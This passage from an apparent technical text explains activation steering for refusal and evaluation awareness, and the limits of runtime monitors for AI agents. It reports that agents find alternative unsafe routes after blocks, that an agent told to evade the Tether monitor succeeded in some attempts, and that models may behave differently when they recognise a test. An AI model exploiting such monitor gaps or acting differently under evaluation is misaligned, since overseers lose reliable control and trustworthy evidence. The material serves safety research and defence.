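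v = [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + … + (h_N⁺ − h_N⁻)] / N

Suppose there are two questions. The flattering answers give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2), and the non-flattering answers give (0, 3) and (2, 1), which average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. The second number varies between answers, but it cancels because its average is 2 in both groups.

As with a probe, the vector also includes anything else that correlates with flattery in the examples. If the flattering option were usually labelled A, for instance, the vector would partly represent that letter, so researchers randomise the order of the options.

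### Side effects of an edit

Overwriting `in_quote` leaves `in_tag` unchanged, but an edit along one direction in a network also shifts the readings for concepts whose directions overlap with it. Suppose the model reads a second concept along u = (0.6, 0.8). With h = (3, 4), its reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0. Removing v changes the activations to (0, 4), and the second reading falls to 3.2, though nobody meant to change it. In general,

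change in the reading for u = (change in the reading for v) × (u · v)

Here the first reading falls by 3 and the overlap u · v is 0.6, so the second falls by 1.8.

An engineer who knows about the second concept can protect it by editing along a different direction. Subtracting 3 × (1, −0.75) from h gives (0, 6.25), which brings the first reading to 0 and leaves the second at 5.0. But this edit raises the reading of a third concept, along (0, 1), to 6.25, while the original edit left it at 4. When there are more concepts than dimensions, no edit to one concept can protect all the others.

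In practice, researchers protect the behaviours they consider most important. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a replacement for the MLP block at the steering layer, using examples of the target behaviour and the behaviours to preserve. They steered models towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. On datasets not used in training, the replacement cut the success rate of these requests on Gemma-3-4B from 42% to 14%.

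Side effects can grow much faster than the strength of the edit. Take the earlier case of 100,000 concepts in random directions in a stream 4,096 numbers wide, with a typical overlap of 1/64. Count an unrelated concept as falsely present if the edit alone pushes its reading above 0.5:

| Strength of the edit, α | Typical shift in an unrelated reading | Concepts falsely present |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | About 3 |
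| 16 | 0.25 | About 2,300 |
| 32 | 0.5 | About 16,000 |

Doubling the strength only doubles the typical shift, but the first doubling in the table raises the number of false concepts more than 700-fold. Real directions are not random, so these figures only illustrate why an edit can seem harmless up to some strength and do a lot of damage beyond it.

Experiments also show that strong steering can degrade a model's output. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a small Llama model answered more reasoning questions correctly as steering strength rose from 0, but its accuracy had begun to decline by the time strength reached 0.5, the highest value tested. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that output stayed largely fluent at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6, but fluency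 deteriorated significantly from 0.8. Each method has its own strength scale, so these thresholds do not apply to other methods.

### Letting a detector decide when to steer

A vector that promotes refusal makes a model refuse harmless requests too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with CAST, which uses a second vector c to represent the kind of prompt that should trigger the edit. CAST applies the cosine test from the OrigaMI example, with one extra transformation, and ignores the sign. It adds αv only if the result is above a threshold θ, or only if it is below, whichever separates the training prompts better. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, for instance, CAST checks layer 7 and promotes refusal when the result is below 0.048.

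To find c, Lee and colleagues used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many ordinary instructions. To find v, they combined 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a helpful answer. They then tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
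| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Developers can also combine conditions, as in GAVEL's rules. For example, they can have the model refuse prompts about hate speech or legal advice, or reverse a comparison so that the model refuses everything except health questions.

Later methods replace CAST's single on-off decision with finer control. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that CAST steers the whole answer once it triggers, and that it triggered so rarely in Gemma 2 2B that toxicity barely fell. The paper's method varies the strength continuously. *GAPS* (2026) controls steering separately for each generation step and each neuron. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a classifier to check whether a prompt concerns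 shutting the model down, then tries up to five strengths and applies the weakest that works.

A detector can also set the sign of the edit. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), models classified arguments as logically valid or invalid. The detector predicted validity from the activations, and its prediction determined whether to add or subtract the vector. A refined version of CAST raised one Llama model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Because the detector was already predicting the answer, much of the gain may come from the detector rather than from the edit.

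The harmless prompts in Lee and colleagues' test were ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell from harmful ones. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) used harder cases. They collected 50 harmful prompts that each model had answered. For each prompt, they generated 19 variants with the same harmful intent, five harmless prompts with the same structure, and five harmless prompts that reused its harmful words. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge.

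| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts not refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Unconditional steering | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| AdaSteer (adapts the strength) | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AlphaSteer (learns when to leave activations alone) | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

CAST left the MMLU score almost unchanged because few MMLU questions resemble a harmful prompt, yet it made the model refuse over a quarter of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On Mistral 7B, AdaSteer preserved 96% of the answers to such prompts but lowered MMLU accuracy by almost 12 points. A developer therefore has to test both general accuracy and responses to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

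### How the effect varies between inputs

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. If 60 of 100 answers move 10 points in the intended direction and the other 40 move 5 points the other way, the average improves by 4 points.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that this happens often. In many of its datasets, the edit moved almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction, partly because of a bias toward particular answer letters or words, even though the training examples were balanced. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models tested, so the behaviour or its examples cause much of the problem.

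*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tried several formats for the training prompts, with 250 training and 500 test examples for each dataset and format. Depending on the format, between 29% and 43% of all test examples moved the wrong way. Steering worked best when the differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ pointed in similar directions. Researchers can measure this agreement before steering, and low agreement suggests that the average difference represents few individual examples well.

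### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

A developer who wants different behaviour can usually ask for it in a prompt or fine-tune the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these options with steering on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The task was to work a given concept into answers to unrelated instructions. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

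score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept, then tested that strength on the other half.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
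| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to both detect and steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's weights | 0.098 |

Stronger edits always made answers less relevant to the instruction. The probe's result is more surprising, because probes detected the concepts about as well as the difference between averages did (AUROC 0.940 and 0.942). One likely reason is that a probe's weights partly cancel interference from other concepts, so adding those weights to the activations also disturbs the other concepts. In a program, by contrast, an engineer reads and writes a variable at the same address.

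Steering has improved since then. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that prompts strongly change the activations of some tokens and barely change those of others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. Their method, PSR, learns to imitate a prompt's effect by choosing a strength for each token, and it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes AxBench's conclusion about sparse autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines.

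*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusals and more. The table shows some of the results for the larger model with English instructions. All scores are out of 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
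|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| PSR at every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning (15 concepts instead of 50) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

PSR made the concept more prominent than the written prompt did, but did more damage. When Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, every steering method that had a stronger effect than the written prompt also had worse side effects. They repeated the comparison with a million random weightings of the side effects. On the larger model, the result held in 99.9% of them, and in 92% when they concentrated the weight on only a few side effects.

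Prompts have an advantage in these benchmarks because chatbots learn to follow requests like mentioning a stated topic. Neither benchmark tests a model that has learned to hide something, or one whose user tries to persuade it to ignore its instructions. Lee and colleagues found CAST generally better than prompting at confining a model to one subject, which is a task closer to oversight. But in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), telling a model whether it was being evaluated changed its behaviour more than any steering vector did.

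How steering compares with fine-tuning also depends on the task. In *Abstract Activation Spaces*, a steered Qwen model scored 95.0 on English reasoning problems and a fine-tuned one scored 98.6. In other widely used languages, steering was slightly ahead, at 85.4 to 84.6. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) studied image and video generators tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. On the video generator Wan2.1, steering vectors reproduced all of the improvement from this tuning, and a LoRA of the same size reproduced 70%. But steering fell short when fine-tuning taught a generator to draw a subject it could not draw before. This suggests that steering mainly changes how a model uses abilities it already has.

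### How much general ability steering costs

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) asked how much steering a developer can apply within a fixed limit on lost ability. Raj steered seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, both up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the layer with the largest effect, then the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To allow for chance, Raj applied the limit to the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions.

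| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable setting | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effect on behaviour was almost the same on new data, where the average probability of the intended answer rose by 12.4 points, compared with 12.5 points on the data used for selection. Most failures under the 1-point limit came from the ability tests, though Raj notes that small samples may account for some of them.

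The 3-point limit applied only to the three benchmarks, so other skills could decline further. With the settings chosen under that limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

The multiple-choice results also carried over unevenly to free-form answers. The average flattery score was 2.29 out of 4 without steering, 1.35 when steered down, and 2.77 when steered up. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Some steered answers from Llama 3.1 never ended, a fault that a multiple-choice test cannot reveal.

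### Steering as an experiment

Investigators turned off neurons in a model to test an explanation of why it ranked 9.11 above 9.8. Developers now use steering in a similar way to find out whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises the test.

Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested the method on a case with a known answer. They trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) when it believed it was being evaluated. Steering against evaluation awareness made the model write code during evaluation as it would in deployment. They had computed the steering vector from the model before this training, so it could not simply encode the trained habit.

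Anthropic has used steering on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, quoted in *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions. The model may behave worse when it does not suspect a test, or the edit may have weakened refusal directly because the directions for evaluation awareness and refusal overlap.

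Control edits help distinguish between such explanations. Raj compared each steering vector with random vectors of the same length, with vectors from examples whose labels had been shuffled, and with random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated outputs as much as the steering vector did. The controls had almost no effect on the target behaviour on average, so the size of the disturbance could not explain the steering results. These controls would not rule out an overlap between evaluation awareness and refusal, though. To rule that out, an investigator would also have to measure whether the edit changes refusal in conversations where nothing suggests a test.

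Steering in the opposite direction makes a negative result easier to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing evaluation awareness in a 49-billion-weight Nemotron model barely changed its rate of self-preserving answers. Increasing awareness cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, so steering could affect the rate. Before steering, only 0.8% of the model's responses contained words suggesting awareness, which may have left little to suppress.

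This kind of experiment can be useful even if the edit makes answers less fluent or fails on some inputs. The investigator needs a fair comparison and fresh test questions, as in the 9.8 and 9.11 case, and also evidence that the edit changed the intended concept.

### Steering as a permanent safeguard

A safeguard has to work on the inputs that matter, so a good average effect is not enough. Developers need to know how many harmful cases remain and how many answers steering shifts in the wrong direction, including on disguised requests and in long conversations. They should also test harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, and abilities that were not used to choose the steering strength. There is little reason to steer if a prompt or fine-tuning achieves the same result with fewer side effects.

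Even good results on all these tests would be only statistical evidence. An edit automaton, a monitor that can change a program's actions before they take effect, can be proven to always block certain actions. A steering vector changes the probabilities of a model's outputs and offers no such guarantee. It also needs to be rechecked after each update to the model, as do the labels a monitor depends on.

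## Runtime enforcement: what a monitor can guarantee and what its alarms cost

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a runtime monitor can enforce only safety properties if it sees only the steps of one run and can respond only by halting the program. A safety property is a rule that some bad event never happens, where any violation occurs within a finite number of steps. The term is technical, so it can include a trivial rule about file access and may exclude a rule that protects people.

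### What a halting monitor can enforce

The result follows from what the monitor can know. It sees neither other runs nor the future of the current one, so an enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
2. Once a partial run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later makes it acceptable. The monitor cannot count on a later repair, because the program might stop before making it.
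3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file, which would keep the file's contents from leaking. The monitor needs to remember only one fact:

```
file_read = False
for step in steps_the_program_attempts:
    if file_read and step == "Send":
        halt()
    if step == "FileRead":
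        file_read = True
    allow(step)
```

If the program attempts Send, FileRead and Send, the monitor allows the first two steps and halts the program before the second Send. The rule meets all three conditions because a violation can be detected from the run's steps alone, no later step can take the message back, and the violation happens at a particular Send.

A rule against information flow fails the condition that each run be judged by itself. Suppose a program holds the secret number 3 and prints 7. The output reveals nothing if the program always prints 7, but it reveals the secret if the program prints the secret plus 4. A monitor that sees only the secret and the output can't distinguish these cases without knowing what the program would print for other secrets. The monitor can also create a leak by halting the program. If it does so only when the secret is odd, an observer can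 learn whether the secret is odd from whether the program finishes. Monitors that claim to prevent information flow therefore enforce a stricter rule, as Schneider notes. The file rule is an example, since it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

Unbounded availability, such as the rule that everyone who asks for a printer eventually gets it, fails the condition about finite violations. However long somebody has waited, the printer may still become free, so no finite part of a run breaks the rule. A limit of ten steps would make the rule a safety property, and a monitor could enforce it by halting the program before the eleventh step. A limit of ten seconds would also make it a safety property, but no monitor could enforce that limit by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program halts. The enforceable rules are therefore some, but not all, of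 the safety properties.

The printer example also shows that such a guarantee can be worth little. Halting the program satisfies the rule, but then nobody gets to use the printer. A monitor that halted every program at the start would violate no safety property, but it would be useless.

### Rules for one answer and rules that compare answers

Schneider wrote about programs, so applying the result to models is an inference. The steps of a run could be the tokens of an answer or the tool calls of an agent. "Never print this password" is then a safety property, and a monitor that sees each token before the user does can enforce it exactly, but that would not stop the model from printing the password with spaces between the letters. Schneider makes the same point about Send. A program may have many ways to send a message, and the engineer has to find them all.

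*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that enforcement guarantees need a policy in a precise language and typically also a well-defined set of actions, while agents combine tools as they go and visit arbitrary web addresses. The list of actions an agent could take may therefore have no end.

A model that judges loan applications might be required to give the same answer whatever the applicant's gender. No single run can break this rule by itself, because a refusal is a violation only if the model would have accepted the same application from someone of another gender. This is an information-flow rule, with gender as the secret.

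A developer can still check whether gender affects a decision by running the model again on an altered application and comparing the decisions. This goes beyond Schneider's class, which by definition excludes mechanisms that use information about alternative runs. Models are well suited to this check because a forward pass changes nothing in the outside world. If gender appears only in one field with three possible values, three runs show whether that field affects the decision for that applicant, provided that the developer turns off random sampling and makes the arithmetic repeat exactly. The result doesn't extend to other applicants, and the check misses any effect of a first name that suggests a gender. It also triples the computation, and it would be much harder for an agent whose runs send real emails.

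*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that avoid the extra runs by comparing each new decision with earlier decisions on similar inputs. If we count the model's whole history of decisions as one long run, this version of the rule is a safety property, because any violation shows up after finitely many decisions, as two that conflict, and no later decision can undo it. The rule is also weaker, because it covers only inputs the model actually receives. If a model treats women worse than similar men but no similar man ever applies, the monitor cannot detect the unfairness.

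### Monitors that edit actions

A monitor could do more than halt the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compared four kinds of monitor. The right-hand column gives possible counterparts for models.

| Monitor | What it can do | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program | End the answer or shut down the agent |
| Suppression automaton | Halt, or drop single actions | Filter out a sentence or refuse one tool call |
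| Insertion automaton | Halt, or add actions | Add a warning to an answer |
| Edit automaton | Drop and add actions, and so delay or replace them | Hold back an answer and rewrite it |

Steering most resembles the edit automaton, because both change what the system does without ending the run. But a developer who steers a model still needs a separate check on its output to guarantee anything about that output.

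Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule. It is transparent if it leaves a run that already obeys the rule unchanged, or changes it only in ways that make no difference. Soundness alone would be easy to achieve, because a monitor could replace every run with the same harmless one.

San Francisco's cable cars illustrate insertion. Passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. If somebody boards without having shown a ticket, a halting monitor must either allow it, and risk that they never show one, or halt what may be a valid run. An insertion automaton instead inserts the action of showing a ticket just before they board. Similarly, a monitor could add a safety warning to every answer that mentions a drug dose, since repeating a warning does little harm.

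An edit automaton can also delay an action until later actions show whether it is allowed. In another example, where customers must pay for the apples they take, the monitor holds back the "take" action until the payment arrives and then releases both together. The same method can protect the password. A halting monitor that stops the output at the last character has already shown the user the rest, but an edit automaton can hold back any text that might be the start of the password until the next characters rule that out.

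Much of the extra power depends on the monitor's ability to delay actions. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, and the monitor must release each action of a valid run before it receives the next, all four kinds of monitor enforce only safety properties. If the monitor may wait, an edit automaton can enforce any checkable rule about single runs that eventually end. It holds actions back until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases them. A company could do this with a chatbot by checking each complete answer before showing any of it, but users would have to wait longer.

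*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the theory to programs that never end. A monitor can still withhold actions until the run obeys the rule, provided that every valid endless run keeps returning to points where it does. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It opens file 2 before closing file 1, opens file 3 before closing file 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, but some file is always open after the start, so a monitor that waited for a valid moment would never release anything.

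Waiting also fails when the program needs a response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses agents whose actions are all irreversible in this way. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the monitor allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but blocking the payment may spoil a run that would have been valid. Ray proves that a monitor which must decide before each irreversible action can enforce only safety properties, even if it can substitute one action for another. Schneider's limit therefore still applies to emails and payments, which are among the actions people most want to control.

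### A monitor for coding agents

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor similar to the Send and FileRead one, for agents that type commands into a computer. In its example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and uploads the report again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and block the second, even though the two commands are identical.

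Tether does this with labels. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds any network request at a gateway, and records the calls the command makes to the operating system. It translates these calls into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. Copying the inventory gives the report the label "sensitive", and the policy blocks uploads of sensitive files. Tether makes a command's file changes permanent if the policy permits the command, and discards them otherwise. The disposable copy lets Tether delay file changes as an edit automaton would, but Tether must decide whether to allow a network request before releasing it. The labels follow data through any number of copies, whereas several earlier monitors give only one-step or short-horizon guarantees, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026).

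Tether cannot determine exactly where information flows, so it enforces a stricter rule. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing information from the first.

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with the Auto Mode of the coding agent Claude Code, in which a language model reviews commands. They replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. The agent did only its assigned task in some runs and also attempted an attack in others.

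| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether can trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. For example, an agent that puts malicious code into a file it has permission to edit doesn't break any rule about data flow. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so the false alarm rate could be higher on unfamiliar tasks.

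Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands that read secret files, such as a search through every file on the machine. The other 57 came from edits to protected files or contact with websites that the task had not called for. Sistla and colleagues consider those denials justified, so "false alarm" here means only that the run contained no planned attack.

### Alarms when harmful cases are rare

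Schneider's monitor detects a Send with certainty, but many rules for models refer to something a monitor can only estimate. Ray gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. Ordinary code can enforce a daily limit on transfers, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. A rule against emailing personal information to strangers depends on a judge that sometimes misjudges what counts as personal information. The monitor can still guarantee that no email the judge scores above a threshold goes out, but not that every email containing personal information will be blocked.

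The cost of those mistakes depends on how rare the harmful cases are. Suppose a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks a million conversations, 100 of them harmful. It flags 95 of the harmful ones and 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. Of the 10,094 alarms, fewer than 1% are right. In general, if b is the share of cases that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate,

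share of alarms that are right = r b / (r b + f (1 − b))

| Harmful cases per million | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

AUROC and balanced accuracy don't reveal this problem because neither depends on how common harmful cases are. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge the problem for Tether. If 100 runs in a million were attacks, Tether's detection and false-alarm rates would produce 100 true alarms and about 46,500 false ones.

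The effect of a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If a person spends five minutes on each of the 10,094 alarms, finding the 95 harmful conversations takes about 840 hours. If the monitor blocks conversations automatically, it blocks 9,999 harmless ones. If the alarm only triggers a stronger check, as in the cascade for Gemini, each false alarm uses some extra computation. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. If both monitors react to the same harmless phrases, the second removes far fewer false alarms.

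If a monitor has 95% recall and its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes 14 separate harmful attempts has a 51% chance of getting at least one past it.

### From a score to an alarm

A developer who wants a false positive rate of 0.01% must be able to set a threshold that achieves it. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a study from October 2026, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud tested how well thresholds hold up in four settings:

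| Setting | What the monitor predicts | What counts as one case |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation | A prompt |
| LASR | Whether a small Llama model will refuse | A request |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output | Ten attempts at a task |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browsing agent will fail its task | A group of similar tasks |

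In each setting, Gao compared a monitor of visible text, a monitor of activations, and a joint monitor that combines them. The text monitor used word statistics and, in every setting except Models Under Pressure, forecasts from a larger language model. Gao set each threshold on separate data to limit false alarms to either 5% or 10%, then applied it unchanged to the test cases.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | Actual false alarms, 10% limit |
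|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| | Joint | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| | Joint | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
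| | Joint | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |

A monitor with a high AUROC can still catch little at a strict threshold. On AgentDojo, another activation monitor that averaged over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. To see how this can happen, suppose 10 of 100 harmless cases score higher than every harmful case and the other 90 score lower. The AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold that flags only five harmless cases catches no harmful ones.

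The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case, because false alarms add up over repeated attempts, as they do over the tokens of a long conversation. If a monitor independently flags 5% of harmless attempts, it raises at least one alarm in about 40% of harmless sets of ten. Gao set the AgentDojo thresholds on whole sets of ten attempts, so those thresholds already allow for this.

Even so, with the limit set at 10%, there were about twice as many false alarms on AgentDojo as intended. The activation monitor would have had only a 0.17% chance of a result this bad if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold. The two sets contained different user tasks, so this is a case of distribution shift.

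Setting a threshold also takes more data than one might expect. Suppose the developer puts the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. The threshold is too low if more than 5% of all harmless cases would exceed it, and the chance of that is at most 0.95ᵐ. To keep this chance below 5%, the developer needs

m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

or 59 independent harmless cases. A 10% limit takes 29. ST-WebAgentBench provided 23, so Gao set no threshold there, although the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874. By the same formula, the 0.01% rate in the base-rate table would take about 30,000 cases. A company with millions of conversations could collect that many, but it would have to know that they were harmless and that future traffic would resemble them.

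Ray met a similar limit when setting thresholds to cap the share of harmful items that get through. The data contained 35 harmful items, and Ray used half of them at a time to set the threshold. At a cap of 5%, the resulting thresholds made all 23 judges block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because half of 35 is fewer than the 19 harmful examples the procedure needs for a 5% cap, however good the judge is. At a cap of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of harmful items but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

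Gao's comparison partly supports reading activations. At the 5% limit, the joint monitor caught 26 percentage points more than the text monitor on Models Under Pressure, where the text monitor was simplest, and 11 points more on LASR. It had no advantage on AgentDojo. The model computes activations from the text, so in principle they contain no information that the full text lacks, but they can make that information easier to extract.

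None of the four settings met Gao's full standard for a valid alarm policy, which included catching 80% of cases at both limits. The study establishes that a good probe score cannot replace testing the threshold on the cases, and in the units, that the monitor will meet in use. Gao does not present 80% as a universal requirement, or the results as evidence that activation monitors generally fail. Both agent tests used one layer of one model with 7 billion weights, and both had slightly fewer test cases than planned.

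### Agents that react to the monitor

The theory of edit automata assumes that a program attempts a fixed sequence of actions, regardless of how the monitor edits them. Agents break this assumption because they usually learn when a monitor refuses a tool call and choose their next step accordingly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that agents sometimes find another unsafe route after a monitor blocks the direct one. Unlike ordinary programs, models can also partly influence what their monitors observe.

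Ray shows that tests on unmonitored runs cannot reveal the effect of an agent's reactions to a monitor's interventions. Two agents may behave identically when nobody intervenes, but after a refusal, one stops and the other tries a new violation. Recordings made without a monitor are the same for both agents, so no analysis of them can show that the second agent needs further blocking.

To measure the effect, Ray reran an agent with a monitor in place. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, ran for 949 episodes in each condition while a second model evaluated its tool calls.

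| Judge | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Model with 7 billion weights | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Model with 3 billion weights | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter judge stopped most attacks, but did so by blocking more than three-quarters of everything the agent tried. The more selective judge preserved nearly all of the agent's usefulness but had no statistically significant effect on attacks.

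On 389 tasks that Ray compared one by one, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter judge and 5 succeeded only with it. For the more selective judge, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes led the agent into attacks it would otherwise have avoided, though ordinary variation between runs could explain some of these cases.

Tether's main results come from recorded runs, so they don't include this kind of reaction. Sistla and colleagues therefore ran a live test on ten tasks, in which they told an agent to get past the monitor and let it continue after each refusal. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third. Each success exposed a specific gap in how Tether traced commands, which the researchers could close in the code. Developers of a learned detector can retrain it on the cases it missed, but they then have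 to measure its false alarms again.

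## Formal proof and test coverage before deployment

Formal verification proves, before anyone uses the system, that every input in a stated set leads to an acceptable output, whereas a runtime monitor can check only the runs it observes.

With line 10 corrected, a short argument proves that `strip_markup` never outputs `<`, however long the text is. Both variables start as false. The program can set `in_quote` to true only inside a tag, and it can leave a tag only while `in_quote` is false, so it is never inside a quotation while outside a tag. This is Zeller's assertion, which now holds without a run-time check. If the next character is `<` and `in_quote` is false, line 7 runs and nothing reaches the output. If `in_quote` is true, the program must be inside a tag, so line 13 cannot run. A monitor that withheld any output containing `<` would therefore never be triggered.

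This argument is short because the variables have known meanings. Tools that verify networks have to reason about the numbers alone.

### What a proof about a network establishes

For a network N, the statement to prove usually has the form "for every input x in a set X, the output N(x) lies in a set Y". The most common example concerns an image x and a small number ε:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then N gives x′ the same label as x

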